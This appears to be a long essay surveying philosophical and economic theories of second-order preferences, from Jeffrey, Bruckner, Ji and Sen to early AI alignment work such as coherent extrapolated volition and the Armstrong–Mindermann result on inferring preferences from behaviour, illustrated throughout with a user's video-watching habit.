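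One can reconstruct an argument for this conclusion from three assumptions. The smoker judges preferences as she judges everything else, by her present probabilities and desirabilities. Preferring an act makes her more likely to do it. And she cares which preference she has only because of what it would lead her to do.

Now let smoking be worth 5 to her and abstaining 3, whichever she prefers. Suppose she would smoke on 90% of evenings if she preferred smoking, and on 20% if she preferred abstaining. Preferring smoking is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8, and preferring abstaining is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. Preferring smoking is worth more whatever the exact percentages, as long as she smokes more often when she prefers to. By her own valuation, a preference for abstaining would be a sort of fault, because it would make her miss out on cigarettes.

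A defender of Jeffrey should reject the assumption that a preference matters only through the acts it leads to, because it is false of most smokers. In the table above, abstaining is worth 0 with the craving and 9 without it, because the craving is unpleasant whatever the smoker does about it. The assumption is also false of Ruth if she lies awake with her phone locked away, bothered that she still wants the videos. It could be true of someone who regards her tastes purely as a means of getting things, and the argument seems to succeed against her.

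Rejecting that assumption isn't quite enough to keep Jeffrey's pattern. Suppose the smoker is certain that she will smoke if and only if she prefers smoking. "I smoke" and "I prefer smoking" are then true in exactly the same situations, so the averaging formula gives them the same desirability, and it does the same for "I abstain" and "I prefer abstaining". If we move the 0.2 in the middle row of the table to the top row, smoking and preferring smoking are both worth 5, and abstaining and preferring abstaining are both worth 9, so she no longer prefers smoking. To keep the pattern, she has to think she might act against her preference. If the bottom row stays at 0.1, she has to give more than an 8% chance to preferring smoking but abstaining.

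Real smokers can easily give it that much, since closed shops and long flights can keep them from smoking. But a critic may reply that Jeffrey was talking about free choices, with a packet on the table. The defender should then point out that abstaining became so attractive when the middle row emptied because it was now a sure sign of having lost the craving, though it would do nothing to remove it. Jeffrey discusses such problems in *Decision*, where people see their acts as "mere symptoms of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could", and looks for a solution in how their probability judgments change. If the smoker instead compares her options with her present craving held fixed, smoking is worth 5 and abstaining 0, so she prefers smoking again. The pattern survives, but the defender no longer uses the plain averaging formula to compare acts.

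The objection is much harder to answer for someone who defines preference by choice. On that definition, a person's acts always match their preferences, so nobody could fit Jeffrey's description. An engineer who takes Ruth's first-order preferences from her behaviour and then adds a field for her second-order preferences is therefore using "preference" in two senses. The videos field records what she does, and the other field records what she wishes she felt. Recording both may be sensible, but the engineer can't assume that the two entries are measured on one scale.

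Pérez Carballo accepts that the unwilling addict seems not to endorse her own preferences. He rejects Jeffrey's way of thinking about her predicament and ends by considering two related ways. A designer persuaded by him could still record Ruth's complaint, perhaps as one of Watson's values or Bratman's policies, but not as a preference for a different preference.

### Bruckner: one ordering

Even if Jeffrey's smoker is consistent, her ranking doesn't determine how much weight her second-order preference should have when she decides what to do. In 2011, Donald Bruckner addressed that question only in terms of instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people's actions serve their ends. He rejected both the view that second-order preferences override first-order ones and the view that they add force to the first-order preferences a person would like to have.

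Bruckner's example of Kara challenges the view that second-order preferences always override first-order ones. Kara prefers saving now to spending now, but she has a second-order preference to prefer spending. On the overriding view, she ought to spend her money, but Bruckner thinks her second-order preference carries little weight. The overriding view is tempting because the usual examples are addicts and smokers, who tend to have second-order preferences that most of us approve of. Bruckner also distinguishes a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective judgment about a first-order preference, and people who find the overriding view convincing may be imagining the reflective judgment.

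A. C. W. Bethel had described a similar case in 1980. He imagines that he desires things like Porsches and also wants to be rid of those desires. He might conclude that he ought to try to get rid of the second-order desire, because "it is spoiling my fun". An assistant that automatically sided with second-order preferences would then act against his considered verdict. It would hide the car advertisements from him and make him still more uncomfortable about a taste he has decided to enjoy.

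The more modest view is that Ruth's second-order preference adds to the case for sleep without settling it. But going to bed tonight may do nothing to make her prefer sleep. If it doesn't, she will have given up her videos and gained none of what her second-order preference is for. This view also risks counting the benefits of sleep twice. If Ruth wants to prefer sleep because it is good for her, those benefits are already part of the case for going to bed.

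Bruckner proposes putting second-order preferences into the person's ordinary ordering, alongside her preferences about videos, money and everything else. Ruth wants to become someone who prefers sleep, much as she might want to learn Spanish. That gives her a reason to do things that would help her become that person, just as wanting to learn Spanish is a reason to take lessons but not to order paella. In Bruckner's terms, second-order preferences bear on an action only insofar as it helps change or maintain first-order preferences.

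Bruckner assumes that preferring one thing to another gives a person a reason to pursue it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard denies this, and holds that a preference provides a reason only if the person endorses it on reflection. On her view, Ruth's preference for videos might count for nothing, and there would be nothing for her second-order preference to override. Anyone who wants to give second-order preferences more weight than Bruckner does has to dispute this assumption, because examples such as Kara's won't persuade someone who doesn't accept it. Bruckner does give endorsement a role elsewhere. In 2009 he argued that when people adapt their preferences to what they can get, like the fox who decided the grapes were sour, the new preference is rational if they would endorse it on reflection, even if they haven't actually reflected.

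### Serving a choice and changing a habit

Bruckner's proposal affects what Ruth's evening assistant should suggest. Suppose that, in her single ordering, tonight's videos are worth 5, sleep is worth 3, and becoming someone who prefers sleep is worth 400, since she would enjoy the benefit for years. If one early night makes no difference to her preferences, the assistant should offer the videos. If it raises the chance of the change by more than half a percentage point, the assistant should suggest bed, because 0.5% of 400 is 2, the difference in value between the videos and sleep. Over 30 early nights she would give up 60 in value, so they are worthwhile if together they raise the chance by more than 15 percentage points.

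An assistant that let Ruth's second-order preference override her first-order one would send her to bed every night, whether or not this ever changed her. So would one that added a fixed bonus of 3 for sleep. Under Bruckner's proposal, the answer depends on how much the evening affects what she will want later, which neither of these assistants needs to know. This is hard to find out, but it is at least the right thing to be uncertain about. The calculation also gives the assistant a reason to treat a single request differently from its default settings. Ruth's wish to be different may have almost no bearing on her request for one particular clip. But it should count heavily when the assistant decides whether the next clip should start automatically every night for a year, because that setting helps maintain the preference she wants to change.

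The same calculation applies to Maya, who is content to want her videos. She may value keeping that preference, and if so, a programme that weaned her off it would be a loss to her even if she slept better.

Bruckner's rule needs care with people who object to acting on a desire more than to having it. If Ruth wants to act on her desire for sleep *tonight*, she gets what she wants by going to bed because she wants to sleep, even if she craves videos just as much tomorrow. A single ordering can accommodate this by ranking "I go to bed because I want to" above "I go to bed because my phone has died". The assistant still has to know whether she objects to having the craving or to acting on it, since only the first calls for a change in her tastes. Bruckner's conclusion is also limited to which actions are rational. He leaves aside well-being, which some philosophers define by second-order preferences.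 Peter Railton, for example, holds that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want under idealized conditions. A designer who aims at users' well-being in Railton's sense could accept everything Bruckner says about rational action and still give Ruth's wish more weight.

*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* sets out a procedure for people who have decided that their second-order preference should override their first-order ones. It adapts the AGM theory of belief revision, an account of how a rational person changes her beliefs on learning something new. The person starts with an initial preference order and revises it, treating her second-order preference as the new information. Say Ruth ranks videos above reading and reading above sleep, and the new information is that sleep goes above videos. If she adds this without changing anything else, her preferences become circular.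 She has to give up either "videos above reading" or "reading above sleep", and the procedure uses a ranking of the comparisons themselves to decide which. This is useful for keeping preferences consistent, since a change in one often has consequences for others. It provides no argument against Bruckner, because it starts after the person has accepted the new preference.

Franklin and colleagues argue that a designer can't avoid second-order preferences by asking what Ruth would prefer after calm reflection with full information. These conditions are themselves second-order preferences, because whoever imposes them prefers preferences formed that way to preferences formed under pressure or in ignorance. The choice of conditions can matter. Franklin and colleagues cite research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones, so someone who values consistency might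 have a reason not to be calm. They also conclude that any framework for the ethics of changing people's preferences needs second-order preferences. Bruckner can agree, since he thinks second-order preferences matter precisely for actions that change preferences.

### Ji's model of the act of choosing

The economist Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, defines "preferring a preference" more behaviourally, as preferring to behave as if one had that preference. For example, someone who prefers "preferring sleep to videos" values willingly giving up videos for sleep more than willingly giving up sleep for videos.

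The model has a chooser, Bob, and an evaluator, Amy, who may be the same person. Amy ranks acts of choosing, written (x, A), where A is the menu Bob faced and x is what he took from it. So (sleep, {sleep, videos}) and (sleep, {sleep}) are different acts, although Bob sleeps in both. Amy doesn't care how Bob ranks the options he turned down, or whether he was indifferent between some of them. She also has an ideal ranking of the options, the one she thinks Bob should have, and it stays the same from menu to menu. In the basic model, she doesn't care about outcomes for their own sake.

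Ji's central axiom, Relativity, requires that for any two menus A and B there be some x in A and some y in B such that Amy is indifferent between (x, A) and (y, B). The reason is that a person can always choose well from a bad menu or badly from a good one. Ji's example is an investor looking for a partner who cares about money. One candidate took \$10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took \$20 when he could have had \$30. The investor prefers the first, even though the second ended up richer. If Relativity failed, Amy would prefer every choice from one menu to every choice from another, so she would be judging the menus instead of Bob's choices.

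The axiom implies that all choices from one-option menus are equally good. If Bob could only sleep, or could only watch, he gave up nothing, and Amy has nothing to judge. The axiom also implies that every menu contains a neutral option, r(A), which is exactly as good to choose as having no choice. This requires menus to include random mixtures of their options. If parents ask a child which of them he prefers and he flips a coin, they may well say that it doesn't count, which would make the coin flip the neutral option.

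Together with the standard axioms of expected utility, these conditions hold exactly when Amy's ranking has a simple numerical form:

$$V(x, A) = v(x) - v(r(A))$$

The function v is the utility function for Amy's ideal ranking. The value of an act of choosing is the ideal value of what Bob took minus that of the neutral option. Ji measures the gap between the two values with gambles, as Ramsey did. Amy ranks (x, A) at least as high as (y, B) exactly when, by her ideal ranking, a coin toss between x and r(B) is at least as good as a coin toss between y and r(A). In terms of utilities, v(x) + v(r(B)) is at least v(y) + v(r(A)), and rearranging this gives the difference in the formula.

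The representation identifies Amy's ideal ranking, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit, and the ideal value of the neutral option on each menu. The neutral option shows how demanding she is. Ji illustrates this with another example, in which a parent values homework at 10, playing outside at 2 and television at 0. Bob can do homework or watch television, and does homework 55% of the time. Cindy can play outside or watch television, and always plays outside.

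| The parent's neutral option | Bob's score | Cindy's score |
|---|---|---|
| The best on the menu | −4.5 | 0 |
| The worst on the menu | 5.5 | 2 |
| Halfway between them | 0.5 | 1 |

Ji reads positive scores as pride and negative ones as guilt or disappointment. The parent who measures from the best option can never be proud of either child, and rewards Cindy for not falling short. The parent who measures from the worst option is impressed by Bob. The parent who measures from a point in between rewards Cindy, but would reward Bob if Cindy had had no television to resist, since her score would then be 0. All three parents have the same ideal ranking, so asking them only "What should your children prefer?" would not reveal how they differ.

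A further version lets the neutral option depend on temptation. Let u be what Amy expects Bob to want. The value of the neutral option is then the highest value of v + u on the menu, minus the highest value of u. Ji describes an alcoholic who can choose coffee, non-alcoholic beer or wine. Suppose the drinks' ideal values (v) are 10, 6 and 0, and their expected appeal (u) is 0, 5 and 8. The highest sum is 11, for the non-alcoholic beer, and the highest appeal is 8, so the neutral value is 3. Subtracting this from each ideal value gives coffee a score of 7, non-alcoholic beer 3 and wine −3. He can be proud of choosing the non-alcoholic beer and prouder of choosing coffee. Picking filtered water over tap water, which nobody is proud of, scores zero because he is expected to want the option he ought to want.

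One odd but believable consequence is that removing the best outcome from a menu can allow a better choice. Someone dividing money may be proud of choosing a fair split over a selfish one. If there is also an option that gives both people more than either split does, the choice becomes obvious and the person no longer feels proud of it.

### What the smoker would lose in Ji's model

Jeffrey's smoker ranks propositions about what she prefers, including the craving she would have if she abstained, whereas Ji's evaluator ranks what people do with the options in front of them. Ji illustrates the difference with a killer who has decided not to kill but might still wish he didn't have the desire to. Jeffrey's theory can express that wish, but in Ji's model he has already behaved as if he had the right preference. Ji's basic model also leaves out Ruth's craving when her phone is locked in the box.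 She sleeps because she has no alternative, and the model gives that a value of zero whether the craving torments her or doesn't bother her at all.

Jeffrey's smoking example leaves out how the value of a choice can depend on the other options available, which the model handles well. Ruth might value going to bed with her phone on the pillow more than going to bed with it locked away, even though she gets the same sleep. An assistant that quietly blocked the videos would deprive her of the choice she would have been proud of. An interviewer could ask her about this directly by varying her options while keeping her action the same. Ji argues that scepticism about second-order preferences, including Bruckner's, comes from looking only at rankings of outcomes. With a single fixed menu, v(r(A)) is a constant, so Amy's second-order preference can't be distinguished from an ordinary preference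 between the options. This is a good reason to vary the menu, but it isn't much of an answer to Bruckner, because a method of detecting second-order preferences can't settle his question of how much weight they should have in deciding what to do.

Preferences among preferences are hard to detect, because people usually care about outcomes as well. Ji proposes an experiment in which a recipient has to appoint one of several candidates to divide a sum of money between the two of them. The recipient first sees how each candidate chose in an earlier game with other players. The recipient wants only money, but has to rank the candidates by the preferences their choices revealed. This would test all the axioms directly, but only on a person's preferences about other people's preferences, and Ruth may judge herself by different standards.

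Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, adds outcomes to the main model, so the evaluator now values a choice both for its outcome and for what it reveals about the chooser's preferences. The axioms identify these two values separately. The paper opens with a husband who asks his wife why she didn't just tell him to do the dishes. "Because you should want to do it," she says. The revised model can distinguish her complaint about the dishes from her complaint about his choice to leave them. If he washed them every night but hated it, she might have a third complaint, about his desires. This complaint is the most like the smoker's, but the 2025 paper excludes it.

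## Sen's rankings of preference rankings, from 1974

Amy, the evaluator in Ji's model, grades every choice against one ideal ranking. The economist Amartya Sen thought a single ideal was not enough, because people fall short of their ideals and some shortfalls are better than others. He argued at a 1972 conference in Bristol that we should rank whole preference orderings against one another. Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, applied the idea to the Prisoners' Dilemma, and three years later he generalized it under the name "meta-ranking".

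### One ordering for four jobs

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what he should do, and describe what he actually chooses. Someone who had no use for these distinctions might choose with perfect consistency, but Sen thought "he must be a bit of a fool".

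Sen distinguishes sympathy, where another person's suffering lowers one's own welfare, from commitment, where one knowingly chooses something worse for oneself than an available alternative. If a woman spends her Saturday campaigning out of commitment, she chooses it over resting even though resting would be better for her, so no single ordering can represent both her choices and her welfare.

John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings in 1955. A person's "ethical" preferences are those they would have on impersonal social grounds alone, and their "subjective" preferences are the ones they actually have. Sen thought this was an improvement but still too simple. People often make sacrifices for their neighbourhood or social class, which is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for everybody. One ordering can also be more ethical than another but less ethical than a third,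 and Harsanyi's two labels leave no room for such degrees.

### The definition

Let X be a set of options and Y the set of all orderings of X. A meta-ranking ranks the members of Y. It is complete if it compares every pair of orderings and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. Sen expected that moral meta-rankings would often be partial.

He picks out four members of Y for a single person:

| Ordering | What it ranks the options by |
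|---|---|
| Welfare | How well off she would be, including the pleasures and pains of sympathy |
| Isolated interest | Her personal interests with sympathy left out |
| Choice | What she actually chooses |
| Most moral | What a given moral system favours |

Some of these orderings may not exist, since sympathy can't always be separated from the rest of a person's interests and her choices may not form an ordering. Others may coincide, as when the most moral ordering is also the one she follows. For a case where all four differ, Sen gives one possible moral meta-ranking, from best to worst: most moral, choice, welfare, isolated interest. In this case, the person doesn't live up to her morality, but she behaves better than she would if she considered only her own welfare, and her sympathy for others makes her welfare ordering less objectionable than the one based on her isolated interests.

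We would lose all of this if we recorded only the most moral ordering. Sen wanted to rank the less moral orderings too, because people usually compromise between morality and their other aims, and we may want to know which compromises are better.

The lower places matter for Ruth too. Suppose her options at eleven at night are sleep, videos and answering work email. She ranks videos first, sleep second and email last, but would like to rank sleep first and videos second. So far we have described her second-order preference as a wish to prefer sleep to videos. Three of the six possible orderings would satisfy that wish, including one that puts email first, sleep second and videos last. An assistant could probably get her to that ordering by showing her every message from her manager until she felt unable to ignore them. She would then prefer sleep to videos, as she wished, but she would be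 worse off by her own standards than when she started. Unlike a single wish about sleep and videos, a meta-ranking can place the email ordering below her present one.

### Three orderings for the Prisoners' Dilemma

In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and both want as little time in jail as possible. A player's own move is listed first, so DC means she defects and the other player cooperates. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, scores DC at 4, CC at 3, DD at 2 and CD at 1.

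Sen set two other orderings of the same outcomes beside this one. Macintosh reports all three:

| Preferences | Outcomes, best to worst | Best move if the other cooperates | Best move if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' Dilemma | DC, CC, DD, CD | Defect | Defect |
| Assurance | CC, DC, DD, CD | Cooperate | Defect |
| Other-Regarding | CC, CD, DC, DD | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Two players with dilemma preferences both defect, because defecting is better for each of them whatever the other does. Each scores 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated.

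A player with Assurance preferences has swapped the top two outcomes, so she would rather cooperate with a cooperator than take advantage of him. Cooperating alone is still her worst outcome. Sen thought that two such players would cooperate if each was assured that the other would, and that knowing each other's preferences and rationality would assure them of this. That seems too optimistic. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, points out that universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria of this game, so players also need confidence in what the others will do. If we score the Assurance ordering 4, 3, 2, 1 from the top, a player should cooperate only if she thinks the other is more likely than not to cooperate.

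Other-Regarding preferences remove the problem of confidence. This player would rather be exploited than exploit someone, and she cooperates whatever she expects.

Sen presents both Assurance and Other-Regarding preferences as ones a moral person might have, which puts both morally above the Prisoners' Dilemma preferences. One can argue for putting Other-Regarding first because people with those preferences keep cooperating when it leaves them worse off. The full meta-ranking is then Other-Regarding, Assurance, Prisoners' Dilemma. A reader who sees no virtue in letting others exploit her might reverse the top two, or decline to rank them and have a partial meta-ranking in which the dilemma preferences still come last.

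Suppose both players keep their dilemma preferences, so each still wants the shortest possible sentence, but each *acts* as if she had Other-Regarding ones. Both cooperate, and each scores 3 instead of 2. The scores are based on the dilemma preferences, so both players do better by their selfish ordering when neither follows it. Acting on Assurance preferences works equally well as long as each trusts the other. Sen concluded that people should bring one another up to have moral preferences, or at least to behave as if they had them. In 1977 he used the same idea to explain why people so often cooperate in laboratory experiments. Game theorists had attributed this to a lack of strategic sophistication. Sen suggested that a player might be more sophisticated than the theory assumed, because she might ask which preferences she would like the other player to have and then consider adopting them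 too.

The gain depends on both players taking part. If only one acts on Other-Regarding preferences, she scores 1 and the other scores 4. Macintosh argues that a rational player therefore has no reason to make the change alone. He adds that she can't protect herself by resolving to cooperate only with people who have made the same resolution, because she gains by breaking hers once the other player has moved. His solution is for her to *replace* her preferences with new ones that favour cooperating only with people who cooperate as a result. He is right that a lone player has no reason to change, which is presumably why Sen's conclusion is about how people should bring each other up.

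Macintosh has another objection, which I think fails. He says that someone who ranks outcomes by the dilemma ordering and actions by a moral one is "conflicted, not moral", because she prefers DC to CC and also CC to DC.

The contradiction arises only if a single ordering must describe both her welfare and her choices, and *Rational Fools* rejects that assumption. Her welfare ordering can put DC first while the ordering she chooses by puts CC first.

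A system that learned from her choices would wrongly infer, when she passed up a chance to exploit a colleague, that she likes cooperating more. If it then volunteered her for the colleague's weekend shifts, it would be assuming that she enjoys helping, when for her it is a sacrifice.

### Too many orderings to ask about

Three options have 6 strict orderings, four have 24, and ten have 3,628,800. If we allow ties, the numbers rise to 13, 75 and more than 102 million. Ranking all the strict orderings of ten options would take about 74 million comparisons, even with an efficient sorting procedure. A person making one comparison every ten seconds without stopping would need about 23 years.

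Sen's partial meta-rankings avoid most of this work. His four named orderings form only six pairs, however many options there are. An interviewer could ask a woman whether it would be better to follow her own welfare or to keep choosing as she does now, and she could answer without listing either ordering in full. She would still need to know roughly what each one contains, and people may be poor judges of how they actually choose.

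Another approach is to ask a person for one ideal ordering of the options and derive the ranking of all other orderings from it. Lainé, Ozkes and Sanver (2016) do this in *Hyper-stable social welfare functions*, a study of rules for combining many people's orderings into one. They rank ordering Q above ordering R if Q agrees with the ideal on every pair of options where R does, and on at least one more. To find the ideal ordering of ten options, an interviewer has to ask about at most 45 pairs, and usually fewer.

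In the Prisoners' Dilemma, this rule gives a sensible result for someone whose ideal is Other-Regarding preferences. The dilemma preferences agree with her ideal on three of the six pairs of outcomes. Assurance preferences agree on the same three and on one more, the pair CC and DC. So the rule places Assurance second and the dilemma preferences third, without her having to rank them herself.

The rule doesn't settle Ruth's case. Her present ordering agrees with her ideal about email, and the email-first ordering agrees with it about sleep and videos, so neither gets everything right that the other does. Counting disagreements would rank her present ordering higher, as she would want, because it differs from the ideal on one pair and the email-first ordering differs on two.

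But counting can also go badly wrong. For someone whose ideal is Assurance, the dilemma preferences differ from it on one pair and the Other-Regarding preferences on two, so counting places the selfish ordering closer to her ideal than the generous one. She may well think that if she can't meet her ideal, she should err on the side of generosity. Counting gives every pair equal weight, even though some pairs matter more to people than others. An interviewer who used it would still need to check a few of the results with her.

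Sen saw that this unequal importance could reveal something about the strength of a person's preferences without the gambles that Ramsey's method required. Suppose a person's welfare ordering is sleep, videos, email. We ask her which of two altered orderings is closer to it, one that swaps sleep and videos or one that swaps videos and email. If she says the second is closer, the difference in welfare between videos and email is smaller than the difference between sleep and videos. Sen added that rankings of still higher order could measure her welfare as precisely as anyone liked, though he didn't claim that this was the best way to do it.

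### Silva-Leander's inference from choices

According to Sen, observing choices reveals at most the choice ordering, so learning the other orderings calls for introspection and conversation. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) tried to recover some of the missing information from choices for use in Sen's capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. An index of deprivation built on that approach needs weights for dimensions such as health and schooling, and Silva-Leander wanted those weights to come from people's reasoned judgements rather than market prices.

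Silva-Leander's model gives each person two motives. One is self-centred, though it can include sympathy, and it varies from person to person. The other is reasoned, and he identifies it with Sen's meta-rankings. He concludes that one person's choices can't show which motive produced them. A man who gives to charity may feel an obligation to the poor, or he may be buying loyalty or relieving his own distress at the sight of poverty. Likewise, on the 20 evenings out of 100 when Ruth sleeps, her second-order preference may have won, or she may just have been tired.

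So he turns to groups, with five assumptions about someone who chooses x and leaves y:

- Neither of her motives strictly favours y.
- At least one of them favours x.
- Without further information, the two motives are equally likely to favour x.
- These probabilities are the same for everyone.
- People's self-centred motives are independent of one another.

He also *defines* the reasoned motive as one that all members of a group share. So when many people with different interests agree, they are more likely to be following a common reason than to have interests that happen to coincide. His axiom of revealed meta-preferences makes this a general rule. The probability that a consensus comes from meta-preferences depends on the number of people who agree, and never falls as that number rises.

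A simplified calculation shows how quickly it could rise. Suppose that the shared reason has a one-half chance of favouring x, and so do each person's interests, independently. If we treat reason and coinciding interests as rival explanations of an agreement among n people, the probability that reason explains it is:

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1/2)^n}$$

For one person this is 50%, so we learn nothing from her choice about which motive she acted on. It is 67% for two people and 99.8% for ten.

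Silva-Leander uses these probabilities to rank consensuses by value. One consensus ranks above another if it is more likely to have come from meta-preferences, and under his assumptions a larger consensus never ranks below a smaller one. He also derives a ranking by headcount alone from four axioms that don't mention motives. He accepts the awkward result that the decisions of a large democracy such as India would carry more weight than those of almost any other country, and offers a narrower rule that compares a group only with its own subgroups.

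The method requires only a record of what several people chose from the same options and a count of how many agreed, so it needs no interviews. He suggests a budget passed by an elected parliament, or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as such a record. He also has to assume that nobody coerced or deceived anyone, and that everyone had equal influence and enough information. He concedes that these conditions may never hold, but thinks they are no less plausible than the ones economists need to prove that markets are efficient.

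The assumption that interests are independent is a bigger problem. If ten thousand people on Ruth's side of town watch videos past midnight, this counts as a consensus, because a consensus is formally defined as an option that all the members of a group have chosen. The axiom would then make it almost certain that they watch out of reasoned conviction. The better explanation is that they have similar cravings and phones. Silva-Leander would presumably answer that these people never deliberated together, the same objection he makes to market prices. That is a fair answer, but it means that the evidence of shared reasons is the deliberation, and the number of people who chose the same option is a poor substitute for it.

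His first assumption also excludes Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Someone who takes the drug every time can't have a reasoned preference for abstaining, because the assumption doesn't let either motive strictly favour the option she never chooses. The model allows for conflict only in people who sometimes choose one option and sometimes the other. And since meta-preferences are shared by definition, a wish that Ruth has only for herself isn't one. The method might help a government weigh health against schooling, but to learn what Ruth wants for herself, we still have to ask her.

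### Whose standard, and with what authority?

Even a complete and accurate meta-ranking leaves open what anyone should do with it. Sen himself calls it a structure, not a theory. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) notes Sen's criticism that Harsanyi's two orderings provide no basis for choosing when they conflict, and the criticism applies to Sen's own proposal. Suppose a woman's most moral ordering favours giving her bonus away and her welfare ordering favours keeping it. A moral meta-ranking puts giving first, which she already knew, but it doesn't settle whether she should do what morality favours. Macintosh finds it unclear whether Sen thinks people ought rationally to revise their preferences on their own, or only that others should encourage them to.

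A meta-ranking is more useful to someone who has already accepted its standard. If Ruth can't reach her ideal this year, her assistant can use the lower places to see which of the attainable orderings to help her towards and which to avoid. But they don't give the assistant a reason to defer to her meta-ranking. A ranking of meta-rankings wouldn't either, since the regress objection would apply to that ranking too. The meta-ranking's authority has to come from somewhere else, such as the values Watson describes or the policies Bratman describes.

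The question matters because one person can have several meta-rankings of the same orderings. Sen says a meta-ranking can express an ideology, political priorities or class interests as well as a morality, and can also express which preferences a person would like to have. His examples of this last kind are someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more, someone who wishes he didn't enjoy smoking so much, and a heroin user who is better off with the drug given his present tastes but would prefer not to have those tastes.

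A moral meta-ranking can differ from a ranking by what a person wants to be like. Imagine a woman who grew up watching everyone take advantage of her mother. She ranks her mother's Other-Regarding preferences as the most moral and Assurance second, but she would hate to have her mother's preferences herself. When she ranks them by what she wants to be like, she puts Assurance first, and she might even put the dilemma preferences above Other-Regarding. She isn't confused, and both rankings are sincere. But a system that used her moral ranking to shape her habits would push her towards a life she admires but doesn't want.

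Ruth's moral meta-ranking might contain nothing useful. She probably sees no moral difference between preferring videos and preferring sleep, so she would rank the two orderings equal, and her wish would not be recorded. To find it, an interviewer would have to ask which of these people she would rather be, instead of which of them is better. The moral graph, which AI researchers later built by asking people which values are wiser, also depends on the choice of standard.

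The interviewer should also ask why someone wishes their preferences were different. A woman who wishes she liked vegetarian food more may be thinking of the animals, in which case meat grown without slaughter might fully satisfy her. That meat wouldn't help if she is tired of being the difficult guest at her daughter's table.

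## Second-order preferences in early AI alignment proposals, 2004 to 2022

The woman who is tired of being the difficult guest can say what she wishes she wanted if somebody asks. Early writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, were more ambitious. They imagined systems capable enough to work this out by modeling a person's mind.

### The people we wish we were

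In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions, which include knowing more, thinking faster, and being "more the people we wished we were". He distinguished what a person decides from what he called their volition. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, he has decided on A while his volition is for B.

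Yudkowsky explains the last condition with another example. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI examining Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the justification afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

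The predicted horror can't support this conclusion by itself. If the AI modelled a Fred with *more* hatred, that Fred might regret having spared Steve. The conclusion depends mainly on Fred's second-order preference. Fred, as he is now, wants to be rid of his hatred, and this gives the AI a reason to model less hatred rather than more.

Yudkowsky would also have the AI determine whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what that volition favours. Endorsement then determines only whether a desire is included, not how much it counts, so it can't capture Ruth's preference if she wants her craving for videos to count less on work nights but still count. People may also be unsure who they want to be. Yudkowsky points out that this uncertainty can spread to hundreds of other decisions, and he wants the AI to leave a question open when its predictions become too uncertain.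 He doesn't say how to compute any of this and calls the procedure "something complicated".

The psychologist Keith Stanovich studied the same conflict without considering AI. In a 2011 book on rationality, he describes John, who smokes but would prefer to prefer not to smoke. If John endorses this wish on reflection, he has more reason to see his doctor and stay out of smoky bars. If he finds instead that his preference for smoking is stronger than the wish, the wish may fade. Stanovich uses Robert Nozick's term "rational integration" for agreement between the levels of preference. He also cites evidence that the struggle to reach this agreement makes first-order preferences more sensitive to context, so Ruth's choices might depend more than Maya's on how someone presents the options.

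Stanovich objects to philosophers who treat a person's highest-level desire as her true self. He prefers Otto Neurath's image of sailors who repair a boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Likewise, no level of desire has special authority, and the desires a person relies on to revise others may themselves be mistaken. The image seems to fit the lapsed Baptist, who used a third-order preference to revise a second-order one. But an engineer building a value learner would also need to know how much to rely on each preference.

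### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

A system that can't examine Fred's mind can learn only from his behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published at a conference in 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann proved how little it can learn that way. They describe a person by her policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation. They try to split the policy into a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A planner and reward function fit the policy if p(R) = π.

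Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Observing more behavior can't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. An AI that can't tell which reward function is correct could do badly, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

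Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by favouring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Applied to Ruth, their construction gives explanations like these:

| Explanation | What Ruth wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Sleep, on the whole | Usually gives in to a craving at night |
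| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions |
| Greedy | To do whatever she in fact does | Always does what she most wants at that moment |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid whatever she in fact does | Always does what she least wants at that moment |
| Negated | To go without sleep | Reverses her own aims, then gives in to the craving |

Running the reasonable explanation's planner on its reward gives Ruth's policy. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy explanation. This also works if we start from the shortest program that fits, so these three explanations are all nearly as short as any explanation can be. The negated explanation only adds two minus signs to the reasonable one. An AI therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to tell whether Ruth wants sleep or hates it.

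Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the exact strength of each bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle which choices are irrational, which people disagree about across cultures and even with themselves. This is a conjecture, and a critic can reasonably resist it. Perhaps the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour runs through her real desires and biases, in which case specifying them adds no length. The critic can add that, by similar reasoning, physicists could not use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions.

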